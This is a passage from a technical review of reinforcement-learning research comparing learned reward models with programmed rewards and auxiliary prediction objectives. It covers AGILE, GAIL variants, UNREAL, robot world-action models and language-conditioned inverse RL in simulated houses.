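The shape-building task, GridLU-Arrangements, was closer to a situation where someone would want a learned reward. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no checker for it and judged 200 final states by eye. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model and kept the pair whose policy earned the most learned reward, a selection rule that doesn't require a checker. That agent built the right shape in 58% of episodes.

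The average combines two very different results. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when it had only the four blocks it needed, but 24% of the time when four extra blocks of another colour were in the way. The researchers report that the agent usually worked toward the right shape, but the extra blocks obstructed it and it could not recover. This suggests that the weakness was in the policy, not the reward model. However, no agent trained on a programmed reward attempted the task, so it is unclear how much better one would have done.

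The arrangements task used 100,000 examples, about one in 3,900 of the possible goal states. A program generated random versions of each shape, so the researchers still had to define the shapes in code, but they only needed code that produced examples, not code that recognised every correct state. They suggest that people could label images instead, though labelling 100,000 images would be a lot of work for 36 instructions.

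The researchers also tested whether a trained reward model stays useful when the environment changes. After training the agent on spatial instructions, they made all red squares immovable. Nearly all instructions could still be completed, but sometimes in a different way, such as by moving the other block to the red square. The agent's success rate on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised the success rate to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

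The reward model could help because the meaning of "above" had not changed, only the way to get there. The recovery was partial, perhaps because the policy was slow to unlearn its old behavior or because the reward model made more errors on layouts that were previously rare. Fine-tuning a second copy of the policy with rewards from the programmed checker would help to distinguish between these explanations.

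### Did early mistakes act as a curriculum?

Surprisingly, the agent learned faster from the reward model, an imperfect copy of the programmed reward, than from the programmed reward itself. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the model's early mistakes helped. During the first 20 million steps (4% of training), its false positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on ρ. Its false negative rate stayed under 3% throughout. They suppose that the reward was easy to earn at first and became stricter as the model improved, which would give the agent a curriculum of tasks that go from easy to hard.

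They inferred this from the training curves. They did not add false positives to the programmed reward or remove them from the learned one to see whether the speed of learning changed.

The two agents used the same algorithm, network and settings, so any real difference between them must come from the states where the two rewards disagree. False negatives only withhold reward and are unlikely to speed up learning, so any speedup probably came from the false positives. But this doesn't establish that the false positives worked as a curriculum. Early in training, a network that receives almost no reward has little to learn from, and extra rewards may help it develop useful internal features even if they don't lead the agent toward the goal.

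The success of reward prediction makes this alternative more plausible. Reward prediction adds neither rewards nor false positives, yet it sped up learning about as much as AGILE did. False positives were therefore not necessary for fast learning in this grid world.

The curriculum explanation also fits poorly with the comparison between values of ρ. With larger values, the agent learned faster at the start and the reward model was more accurate early on. False negatives were rare, so most of the early errors must have been false positives. If more false positives meant faster learning, agents with less accurate reward models should have learned faster at the start. A moderate number of false positives might still be better than none, but these runs don't show it.

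A more recent theoretical result describes one way in which a curriculum of near misses could work. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analyse a simple agent that has to finish an episode on top of a target. Their model separates the size of the rewarded region from the delay before the reward arrives. Let d be the distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent tends to finish, and let w be the effective width of the target, which combines its actual size with the spread of the agent's random exploration. When d is large compared with w, the dominant factor in the learning time is

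exp(d² / 2w²)

At d = 4w, this is about 3,000, and doubling w reduces it to about 7. Adding steps before the reward makes little difference by comparison, and mainly causes the agent to straighten its path later.

A reward model that accepts near misses enlarges the rewarded region in a similar way. The agent can find this larger region first, so it is already close to the real goal when the model becomes stricter. This works only if the false positives surround the goal. A model that wrongly accepts an unrelated arrangement would lead the agent there instead. The analysis also covers only a very simple linear policy without instructions. Vastola and Rajan found a much milder slowdown when the environment's features vary a lot between episodes, as the block layouts do in GridLU.

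*HIGhER* reports a more direct test, although its reward for near misses was programmed. The agent had to fetch an object in a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, each with a size, shade, colour and type. An episode ended when it picked something up or after 40 steps. With a reward only for the right object, a DQN agent stayed close to random behaviour and succeeded about 10% of the time after five million steps. With a reward of 0.25 for each matching property, the agent quickly learned to fetch the right object 40% of the time.

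Rewarding near misses can therefore help a great deal, and a designer with access to the true state can do it without a learned reward. Unlike AGILE's early mistakes, however, these programmed rewards for near misses never stop, which can make a wrong object worth more than the right one. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, this happens for an object with three matching properties if the right one takes at least 29 more steps to reach.

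In the same experiment, agents could also do well without any reward for near misses. When an expert program relabelled failed episodes with correct instructions, agents again succeeded about 40% of the time. A learned relabeller did nearly as well, even though only about 20% of its instructions were correct when the agent began to use them. Its accuracy later rose to 78%.

Evidence from other worlds is less favourable to the idea. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that simulated false positives slowed learning significantly. *EAGER* (2022), which adds a bonus from a learned question-answering model to BabyAI's programmed reward, describes the opposite problem, where the shaping becomes less effective because the model too often returns "no answer" and gives no bonus.

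Two experiments would test the curriculum explanation in GridLU itself. The simpler one would train a new policy from scratch on AGILE's finished reward model, which makes few mistakes. If the early false positives caused the fast start, most of the advantage should disappear. The other would add false positives to the programmed reward and phase them out over 20 million steps, placing them near the goal in some runs and at random in others. Comparing these runs would show whether rewarding near misses guides the agent or whether any extra reward works as well.

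### Removing the mislabelled successes

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), including Bahdanau, tested the claim about false negatives directly. They used BabyAI, where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. Their reward model had a memory and judged the whole episode, which some instructions require. After "put the green ball next to the red key", for instance, the final picture doesn't show which object the agent moved.

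The researchers first trained an instruction-following version of GAIL, which treats all of the agent's episodes as failures. They then used BabyAI's programmed checker to remove successful episodes from the negative examples and changed nothing else. The policy never received the checker's reward. This method, which they call oracle filtering, isolates the harm from mislabelling successes.

The table gives success rates, in percent, with small sets of demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions without a reward.

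| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object by location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, approximately | 2,000 | 5,500 | 3,900 |
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Swapped instructions and done detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

Removing the mislabelled successes raised performance by 38 to 47 percentage points, depending on the task. This is much stronger evidence than AGILE's training curves, because only the negative examples changed.

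Oracle filtering isn't useful in practice, because anyone who has the checker could train the agent on it directly. Żołna and colleagues describe AGILE's ranking as a heuristic solution and propose a different one, shown in the last row. They pair each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction, chosen at random. For example, if the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did so, the episode becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball". The new pair is almost certainly a real failure, even when the agent has become good at following instructions.

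This can make the reward model's task too easy. If the room contains no red ball, the model can identify the false pair from the first image, without using the agent's actions. The researchers therefore train a second discriminator, the done detector, to distinguish complete demonstrations from unfinished ones, and average the two rewards. Both rewards have the form −log(1 − D), which rises smoothly with the score. Bahdanau and colleagues had guessed that this form would work in AGILE in place of the cut-off, but had not tried it.

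In another variant, the negative examples came only from the expert's demonstrations, so the reward model was never trained on the agent's own behaviour. On the task of putting one object next to another, this variant scored 97.9% with an eighth of the full demonstration set but only 53.1% with all of it. The researchers suspect the agent exploited the reward model's errors. Adding the done detector raised the score with the full set to 99.6%.

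The method also depended heavily on letting the agent end an episode with a special "done" action, the only point at which it received a reward. Without that option, the method's success on the same task fell from 99.6% to 15.9%.

No agent in these experiments trained on the checker's reward, so unlike AGILE's experiments, they don't compare a learned reward with a programmed one. They do show that a reward model can help when full demonstrations are available but scarce. With the complete sets of 125,000 to 354,000 demonstrations, behavioural cloning solved every task, so the reward model could not improve on it. Behavioural cloning could not have replaced AGILE's reward model, because AGILE's examples are pictures of finished tasks and contain no actions to copy.

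### Descriptions in place of examples

Another way to avoid false negatives is to have someone say what the agent did. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) trained an agent called IMAGINE in a continuous two-dimensional world, where it could move, grasp objects and make animals and plants grow. After each episode, a simulated partner listed the goals that the final state fulfilled. The reward model learned from these as positive examples and from the other known goals as negative ones, so the agent's successes were labeled correctly from the start.

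The policy trained only on the learned reward and succeeded on 95% of attempts at goals the partner could describe. This agrees with AGILE's finding that a learned reward can be enough in a small world. However, Colas and colleagues did not run an agent on a programmed reward for comparison. The partner was also a program that had access to the true state and wrote complete, accurate descriptions, which a person might not do.

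The reward model generalised less well to new instructions than AGILE's. Its F1 score, which falls with both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on held-out ones. The held-out goals were harder than AGILE's because some contained the word "flower", which the agent had never encountered, and others required it to grow plants after it had learned only to grow animals. AGILE's perfect transfer to new combinations of known words is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model handles new words or new kinds of task.

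Even so, the learned reward could improve the policy on some of these goals. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. At first, the agent brought plants food and water equally often. It then began to set itself new goals, such as "grow green tree", by recombining phrases it knew, and practised them using the learned reward. The reward model gave a reward only when the agent brought water, and the agent gradually brought water more often. Across all held-out goals, this practice raised success from 51% to 76%.

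The immovable squares gave a similar result. In both cases, the reward model still recognised the goal in a situation where the policy had not learned to reach it, so further practice on the learned reward helped. The benefit depends on the reward model being accurate enough. A simpler network that processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object had an F1 score of only 0.60 on the training goals, which Colas and colleagues judged too low to train a policy.

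### Programs that a language model writes

Recent work has made programmed rewards easier to write. In *ARM-FM*, Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn a task description and an image into a reward machine, a program that divides a task into stages and gives a reward whenever the agent completes one. For a locked room, the stages might be finding the key, opening the door and reaching the object inside. GPT-4o also wrote the code that detects each stage, so the reward during training comes from ordinary code rather than a network's output.

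The reward machine was tested in MiniGrid, the grid world on which BabyAI is built, on three long tasks with keys, doors and obstacles. A DQN agent with only the sparse reward made no progress, and neither did one with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The agent with the reward machine solved all three tasks almost perfectly, averaged over three runs.

The agent with the reward machine also had an advantage unrelated to its reward, because its policy received a description of the current stage as an extra input. In another experiment, with up to ten tasks at once, Castanver and colleagues tested the two parts separately. With the staged reward alone, the agent could learn but struggled. The descriptions alone helped only slightly, and this benefit soon faded as the number of tasks grew. The agent needed both to keep performing well on all ten tasks.

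## Experiments on auxiliary prediction objectives

In the block world, the agent with a programmed reward matched AGILE's agent once it also learned to predict its own rewards. Its reward function had not changed, so predicting rewards must have helped it learn more from the rewards it already received. Jaderberg and colleagues introduced this technique in UNREAL (UNsupervised REinforcement and Auxiliary Learning), an agent they trained on Atari games and on Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D levels in which agents navigate mazes, collect fruit or play laser tag.

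### How UNREAL predicts rewards

UNREAL uses A3C, the same algorithm as the agents in the block world. An encoder turns each image into features, a memory network combines the features over time, and two outputs give the policy and the estimated value. Training minimises a single loss:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP

L_A3C is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and each λ sets the weight of an extra term. L_VR, value replay, gives the value estimate more practice on recent experience. L_PC is the loss for pixel control. For each cell of a 20-by-20 grid laid over the image, the network learns which actions would change that cell's pixels most, though the agent never acts on this knowledge. L_RP is the loss for reward prediction, which works as follows:

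1. The agent stores its latest 2,000 observations, actions and rewards in a buffer.
2. After every 20 steps, the algorithm draws a sequence of three frames from the buffer. Half the time it draws one that came just before a reward, and half the time one that did not.
3. The encoder processes the three frames, and a small extra network guesses whether the next reward was positive, negative or zero.
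4. The error in this guess adjusts both the small network and the encoder.

Suppose 10 of the 2,000 stored steps earned a reward. With uniform sampling, only 0.5% of the examples would include a reward, so a predictor that always output zero would be right 99.5% of the time. After rebalancing, each rewarded step appears 100 times as often, and the predictor has to learn to recognize the moments before a reward. The critic could not train on this sample because it would learn to greatly overestimate reward.

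Leaving out the other two extra terms, the gradients show which parts of the network the prediction error reaches. Let θ be the weights of the encoder, ψ those of the memory, policy and value layers, and ω those of the reward predictor. One update uses

- for θ: ∇L_A3C + λ_RP ∇L_RP
- for ψ: ∇L_A3C
- for ω: λ_RP ∇L_RP

The prediction error therefore changes the features the policy receives, but not the return inside L_A3C. Training may still produce a different policy, because an encoder of limited size has to reduce both losses.

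Unlike pixel control, reward prediction also needs some rewards in the buffer. Without them, the algorithm has nothing to rebalance, so the method can help an agent that rarely succeeds but not one that never does.

On 13 Labyrinth levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of a human expert's score, compared with 54% for A3C, and matched A3C's best score with about a tenth of the experience. These averages come from the top three runs at each point in training. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the final score of every run in their search over random settings. Each auxiliary task made the agent less sensitive to those settings, so the improvement does not depend on picking the best runs.

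### Learning words in a room with two objects

The Labyrinth tasks had no instructions. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, applied the same idea to an agent that had to learn what words mean. The agent stood in a room, equally far from two objects, and received a one-word instruction such as "striped" or "larger". The 59 instruction words described shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. The agent received a reward of 1 for walking to the correct object and selecting it, and −1 for selecting the wrong one. The episode ended when the agent selected an object, or after 300 steps if it had not selected one.

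Besides reward prediction and value replay, Hermann and colleagues gave the agent two new objectives. Temporal autoencoding trains it to predict the next image from the current image and its action. Language prediction trains it to predict the words of the instruction from its visual input, using layers shared with the agent's vision and language parts.

With reward alone, the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. The agent that learned fastest used all four objectives together.

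This failure differs from the one in the theory of sparse rewards, where whole groups of rollouts contain no positive reward. An agent that wanders into one of the two objects has about an even chance of picking the right one, so positive rewards need not be extremely rare. However, because a wrong choice earns −1, an agent that ignores the instruction averages about 0 whichever object it picks, no better than standing still. Until it connects words with objects, the reward does not favor one way of acting over another. A reward of 0 for a wrong choice would at least have encouraged it to walk up to objects. The experiment used −1 throughout, so it does not show whether reward alone would also have failed with a smaller penalty.

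Language prediction addresses this problem by letting the network learn without any reward. Whenever the instruction is "striped", the room contains a striped object, so the network can improve its predictions by learning what stripes look like.

A second experiment supports the view that the early difficulty is mostly in learning to see and move. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words to three agents that all used the four auxiliary objectives. An agent that already knew two other words learned the new ones notably faster than an agent that started from scratch, and one that already knew 20 learned faster still. Even with these objectives, an agent needed a curriculum of four lessons to learn to fetch an object from a room with a given floor colour, and it could solve each lesson only after the one before.

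### The best five runs out of 16

Hermann and colleagues trained 16 copies of each agent, with some settings drawn at random, and plotted the average of the best five. This choice affects the two main findings in opposite ways.

Reporting the best five of 16 runs makes the failure of reward alone more convincing. If those five learned nothing, neither did the other 11, so one unlucky setting cannot explain the failure. However, all 16 runs drew their settings from the same ranges, and a setting outside those ranges might have worked.

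For the agents that did learn, the selection hides how often they failed. A method that works in only 5 of 16 runs can produce the same curve as one that works in all 16. The curves are useful for showing what the agent can achieve after some tuning, but a researcher who trained it once might get much worse results.

Selecting the best five of 16 runs also makes small differences between the successful agents hard to interpret. If the final scores follow a bell curve, those five average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean of all 16. A method with more variable results therefore gains more from the selection, and could outscore a steadier method with the same average across all runs. The confidence bands do not correct for this because they cover only the selected runs. This effect is too small to explain the gap between learning and no learning, but it makes the exact order of the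 auxiliary combinations less certain.

### Why reward prediction closed the gap in the block world

AGILE's policy and reward model share no weights, so the reward model can improve the policy's features only through the rewards it gives, some of which are false positives early in training. Reward prediction improves the policy's features by repeatedly reusing the few real rewards.

Part of the learned reward's apparent advantage may therefore have come from better representation learning, which a programmed reward combined with an auxiliary objective can also provide.

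Bahdanau and colleagues suggest instead that AGILE's reward model learned a form of shaped reward, because AGILE eased the problem of sparse rewards much as reward prediction did. If so, the model helped by guiding the agent toward the goal. The shaping theorem would not cover this guidance, because AGILE replaces the true reward rather than adding a bonus to it.

The main comparison in the AGILE paper omits one of the four combinations of reward source and reward prediction, a learned reward with reward prediction. If AGILE helps only by improving the policy's features, adding reward prediction should make little difference to it, and AGILE and the programmed-reward agent should learn equally fast when both have reward prediction. If the learned reward also guides exploration, AGILE should learn faster in that comparison. The test would have to compare learning speed, because final success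 rates are too close to 100% to show a difference.

The new combination complicates this test because the agent would learn to predict the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct rewards. A more direct test would keep the programmed reward and have the agent predict the reward model's output as an auxiliary objective. That output would then shape the agent's features without changing the reward it receives. If this agent learned as fast as AGILE's, representation learning would be enough to explain the advantage.

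### When prediction helps and when it hurts

On three Labyrinth levels, Jaderberg and colleagues tried an objective that trains the agent to reconstruct its input image. It sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C alone. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. They attribute the weaker results of reconstruction to the network devoting too much of its capacity to irrelevant parts of the image. A reconstruction loss typically weights every pixel equally, and an 8-by-8-pixel apple would cover less than 1% of one of UNREAL's 84-by-84 images.

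Latent self-prediction avoids this by predicting the network's own features at the next step instead of the image. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes it as a common addition when rewards are too sparse for the agent to learn quickly from predicting value alone. If φ is the encoder and f predicts its next output, the loss is

L_aux = |f(φ(x_t, a_t)) − φ(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1})|²

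where x is the observation and a the action. The encoder can leave out details that do not help with the prediction, such as random noise.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) compares agents that predict the full observation with agents that predict features, adding 16 to 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations in simulated movement tasks. As the noise grew, the agents that predicted the full observation got worse much faster. Both types of prediction did well in tasks with sparse rewards.

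Self-prediction can also do harm. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), it was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and its effect varied more than that of any other part of the algorithm. The suggested explanation is that the extra loss keeps useful information in the critic when the reward provides little. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) adds three prediction losses to the value loss, in the same weighted form as UNREAL. It limits the possible harm by putting a small adapter between the shared features and the self-prediction loss, so that the loss constrains those features less.

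Auxiliary prediction objectives help less when the agent already learns well without them. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), agents had to keep track of the hidden state of a simple machine. An auxiliary loss that trained the agent to predict the true state helped very little on easy versions of the task, because the agent had already learned to track the state from the reward. The loss helped more on harder versions and with a weaker learning algorithm.

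On one hard version of the task in the same study, the agent received an extra input that partly revealed the state, and an objective to predict that input. Its average reward was 0.93. With the extra input but no prediction objective, the average was still 0.90, so most of the improvement came from the input. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to credit the objective instead. The objective had a clearer effect on tests outside the training conditions, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

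### Predicting the future in robot policies

Vision-language-action models start from networks that have already learned from huge collections of images and text, so they might have little left to gain from an auxiliary objective. Several groups tested this in 2026. In their experiments, the policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward:

L = L_action + λ L_future

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the name "world-action model" for a policy that learns to predict both actions and future observations. L_action measures how far the policy's movements are from the recorded ones, and L_future measures its error in predicting what the cameras will show next. These experiments test whether an auxiliary prediction objective improves a pretrained policy that follows instructions, but they cannot compare learned and programmed rewards.

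The table shows success rates, in percent, from comparisons that keep the policy and its training data the same. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and LIBERO-Plus varies the camera position, lighting, wording and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks.

| Study and starting network | Test | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, video generator | RoboTwin | 83.8 | 91.8 |
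| Yuan and colleagues, video generator | LIBERO | 93.5 | 97.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, image editor | LIBERO-Plus | 61.4 | 80.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, vision-language model | LIBERO-Plus | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| *PLaW-VLA*, vision-language model | LIBERO | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| *PLaW-VLA*, vision-language model | LIBERO-Plus | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, pretrained robot policy | Four tasks on a real robot | 42.5 | 61.3 |

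In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed their policy so that prediction could help only through shared weights. During training, the part that chooses actions cannot see the future frames, and after training the policy makes no predictions. On a real towel-folding task with 60 hours of demonstrations, the version without the prediction loss succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the versions with it.

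Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained the same type of policy again and found that the prediction loss helped less on LIBERO, raising success from 95.3% to 97.0%. The baseline did better than in the original experiment, so it had less room to improve. On LIBERO-Plus, the prediction loss raised success from 45.6% to 55.3%.

They then replaced video generation with a simpler objective called foresight. A frozen network encoded the recorded future frame, and they trained the policy together with a predictor that estimated this encoding from the policy's features for the current frame. The loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the encoding. They discarded the predictor and the frozen network after training.

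To test whether predicting the future helps beyond adding a training signal, Yu and colleagues also trained the policy to predict an encoding of the current frame. With the video generator, this gave a success rate of 44.6% on LIBERO-Plus, no better than training without prediction, while predicting future frames gave 55.6%. With the image editor, predicting the current frame raised success from 61.4% to 69.7%, and predicting the future raised it to 80.0%, so almost half of the image editor's gain did not require information about the future.

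The vision-language model gained less, about four percentage points, or about 62 more successes on the 1,506 LIBERO-Plus test tasks in this experiment. That is nearly three standard errors if the trials are independent, though this calculation does not include differences between training runs.

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) measures the effect of learning to predict separately from the effect of using the predictions. Its policy predicts features of future frames and takes those predictions as an input when it chooses actions. The full policy, which also learned from additional videos, succeeded on 72.7% of LIBERO-Plus tasks. Success fell to 67.6% without the prediction loss, and to 69.8% with the loss but without the predictions as an input.

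Researchers disagree about whether a policy should keep predicting after training. Yuan and colleagues found little benefit from doing so on LIBERO and RoboTwin, and skipping the prediction cut the time per decision from as much as 810 milliseconds to 190. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) cites work on a system called Faster-WAM in which predicting during use makes the policy more robust to changes in its surroundings. The *PLaW-VLA* result on LIBERO-Plus, which also involves changed conditions, is consistent with this.

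### Has pretraining made these objectives redundant?

After pretraining, prediction adds little on the standard LIBERO tasks because many policies already succeed more than 95% of the time. The matched comparison in *PLaW-VLA* found a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. The gains from prediction are larger when the test conditions differ from the demonstrations.

*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the hardest case for an auxiliary objective, a policy (π0.5) already pretrained on large amounts of robot data. The researchers attach a network that predicts future video from the policy's shared features, use the prediction error to update those features during training, and then remove the network.

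On a real two-armed robot, with the same demonstrations and amount of training for both policies, successes rose from 34 to 49 out of 80 attempts. Of the 15 additional successes across four tasks, eight came from stacking bowls and only one from hanging a cup. On LIBERO-Plus, success rose only from 84.7% to 85.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with about 10,000 test scenarios. The largest gain in simulation, from 58.3% to 71.2% on RoboTwin, relies on a published score for π0.5. It is weaker evidence than the real-robot comparison because part of the gain could come from differences in training.

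An auxiliary prediction loss can help even a policy that was pretrained on prediction. Yuan and colleagues trained a robot policy from a video generator that had already learned to predict frames from a huge collection of videos. The policy did worse when they dropped the prediction loss during robot training. The loss may have taught it how objects move when a robot handles them, or kept it from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

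An auxiliary objective also cannot replace pretraining. When Yu and colleagues started the video network from random weights and kept the foresight loss, success on LIBERO fell from about 97% to between 71% and 84%, depending on the prediction target. On the towel-folding task, the pretrained π0.5 still outperformed every version of Yuan and colleagues' policy.

*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) pretrains a network to predict features of future video frames, without using any robot actions, and then makes it part of a robot policy. This pretraining improved success under all seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus. A policy without it did not catch up when trained for longer, up to 60,000 updates.

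When experiments compare rewards starting from a pretrained policy, better representations are less likely to explain the differences, because a policy that already recognises the objects and understands the instruction has less need of extra rewards to develop useful features. However, results on LIBERO-Plus and on real robots show that a pretrained policy's features can still improve, so a programmed reward combined with an auxiliary objective remains a useful baseline.

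## Reusing a learned reward in new houses and on new tasks

The usual argument for learning a reward instead of a policy is that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still describes the task. For example, a robot that has learned to fetch a cup in one house needs a different route in the next, but its goal is the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this argument to Stuart Russell. The argument holds only if the learned reward captures the goal and the agent can use it to find a new route.

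### Learning a reward from demonstrations in houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) tested this argument with commands such as "go to the fruit bowl". A reward for this command can be little more than a fruit bowl detector, while a policy has to produce a different sequence of moves in every house.

Their 1,413 tasks used 76 house layouts from SUNCG, a collection of simulated 3D homes. In 697 tasks the agent had to go to a room or an object, and in the other 716 it had to carry an object from one place to another. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks. They tested on 236 tasks that combined familiar objects and places in new ways within the training houses, and on 173 tasks in new houses. The agent moved on a grid and had 30 steps to finish.

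The inputs were simpler than a real robot's. Every command had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The agent received four small images, one for each compass direction, in which the simulator had labelled every pixel with one of 61 classes, so the reward model didn't have to learn to recognize objects by their appearance.

The method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each training step works as follows:

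1. The algorithm picks a task, with its command and ten demonstrations.
2. It computes the optimal policy for the current reward by Q-iteration, which uses a full map of the house to calculate the value of every action in every state.
3. It calculates how often this policy takes each action a in each state s, written ρ_policy(s, a), and how often the demonstrations do, written ρ_demo(s, a).
4. It changes the weights of the reward network in the direction

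Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_policy(s, a)] ∇r(s, a)

If 20% of the steps in the demonstrations are beside the fruit bowl, but only 5% of the computed policy's steps are, the update raises the reward there. It lowers the reward in places the policy visits more often than the demonstrator does, and it stops when their visit frequencies match.

Fu and colleagues used an exact solver so that poor exploration could not interfere with learning what the commands mean. The solver needs a map, but the trained reward network needs only the images and the command.

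### Success rates in new houses

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The cloned policy is a similar network trained to reproduce the optimal action probabilities directly. Reward regression trains the reward network on the output of the programmed reward, which the other methods never receive.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
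| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial reward, exact solver | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward regression | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the cloned policy's success rate fell to about a fifth of its rate on training tasks, while LC-RL's fell to a little over half. LC-RL carried an object to the right place in a new house 32.1% of the time, and the cloned policy never did.

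These results favour transferring the reward, but the comparison was uneven. The cloned policy was already weak on its training tasks, so new houses explain only part of its low score. LC-RL also had more help at test time, because the exact solver could plan a route using a full map of each new house, while the cloned policy had to act immediately without one.

AGILE's 15.1% is harder to interpret because it reflects poor exploration as well as the quality of its reward. AGILE was the only reward-learning method that trained its reward model alongside a policy that learned by trial and error, using DQN, and it never completed a carrying task, even in the training houses. On navigation alone, AGILE reached 30.6% in new houses, compared with 17.2% for the cloned policy, although the cloned policy had done better on the training tasks.

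The adversarial reward with an exact solver removes this handicap. It uses a discriminator, as GAIL does, but computes the policy from a map. It matched LC-RL on training tasks and came within about two percentage points on new tasks in the same houses. In new houses it fell eight points behind, or about 14 of the 173 tasks. That difference is modest for three runs, but in the direction that theory predicts.

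With the same type of network, reward regression did almost twice as well as LC-RL in new houses. Much of LC-RL's shortfall therefore comes from having to infer the reward from demonstrations. The regressed reward still failed on a third of the tasks in new houses, even though the solver had a map. A common error of the learned rewards was a false positive in which the agent was rewarded for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down. Some commands were also ambiguous, for example in a house with two beds.

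### A good reward that the agent never finds

A robot in an unfamiliar house would not have a map, so Fu and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train a DQN agent on the tasks by trial and error. As input, the agent received its position, its direction and whether it was holding the object.

| Reward and learning method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
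| LC-RL, exact solver | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Reward regression, exact solver | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward regression, DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Reward regression, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action. With DQN, even the reward regressed from the ground truth gave success rates of only 7.5–9.2%, about the same as LC-RL's. The better reward made almost no difference because the agent rarely reached the goal, where the reward was. In new houses, LC-RL's success rate was 8.0%, slightly below the cloned policy's 8.5%. LC-RL's large advantage over the cloned policy therefore depended on the solver's map.

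The researchers then added potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential. This raised the regressed reward's success rates to 54.7–58.9%, with no drop in new houses, which shows that the regressed reward was good enough for most tasks once the agent had guidance toward the goal. Shaping of this kind is not a remedy, however, because computing the potential requires the same map as the exact solver.

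The same shaping raised LC-RL's success rates only to 12.9–14.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that rewards inferred from demonstrations are noisier. A patch of hallway that wrongly gives a small reward has little effect on an exact solver, which also takes into account the large reward in the kitchen. But an agent that has never reached the kitchen may learn to stay in the hallway. Inverse reinforcement learning does little to correct such errors, because they don't change the optimal policy or, therefore, how well the reward explains the demonstrations.

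### Why a discriminator may not work as a reusable reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced GAIL, treats the discriminator as a local signal that moves the current policy toward the expert's behaviour. As in AGILE, the discriminator's output for a state depends on how often the current policy visits that state.

If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, it visits every state as often as the expert does, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for the fruit bowl, the hallway and every other place the two visit. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A new agent could not use it to find the bowl. LC-RL's updates also stop when the agent matches the demonstrations, but its reward network keeps the values it has learned.

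In practice, training usually ends before the discriminator becomes completely flat. The adversarial reward with an exact solver still reached 66.9% on training tasks. AGILE also counters this flattening by filtering negative examples, and its frozen reward model was still useful in the test with immovable red squares.

A reward can keep its values and still depend too much on the environment where it was learned. Let r(s, a) be the true reward and T(s, a) the state that action a leads to in the training environment. The reward

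r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

has the same best policy as r, because the difference is a potential-based bonus. Demonstrations from that environment therefore can't distinguish the two. Now suppose a new wall stops action a from leading to T(s, a). The learned reward still pays the agent for trying to go there, and the bonus no longer has the form that the shaping theorem requires.

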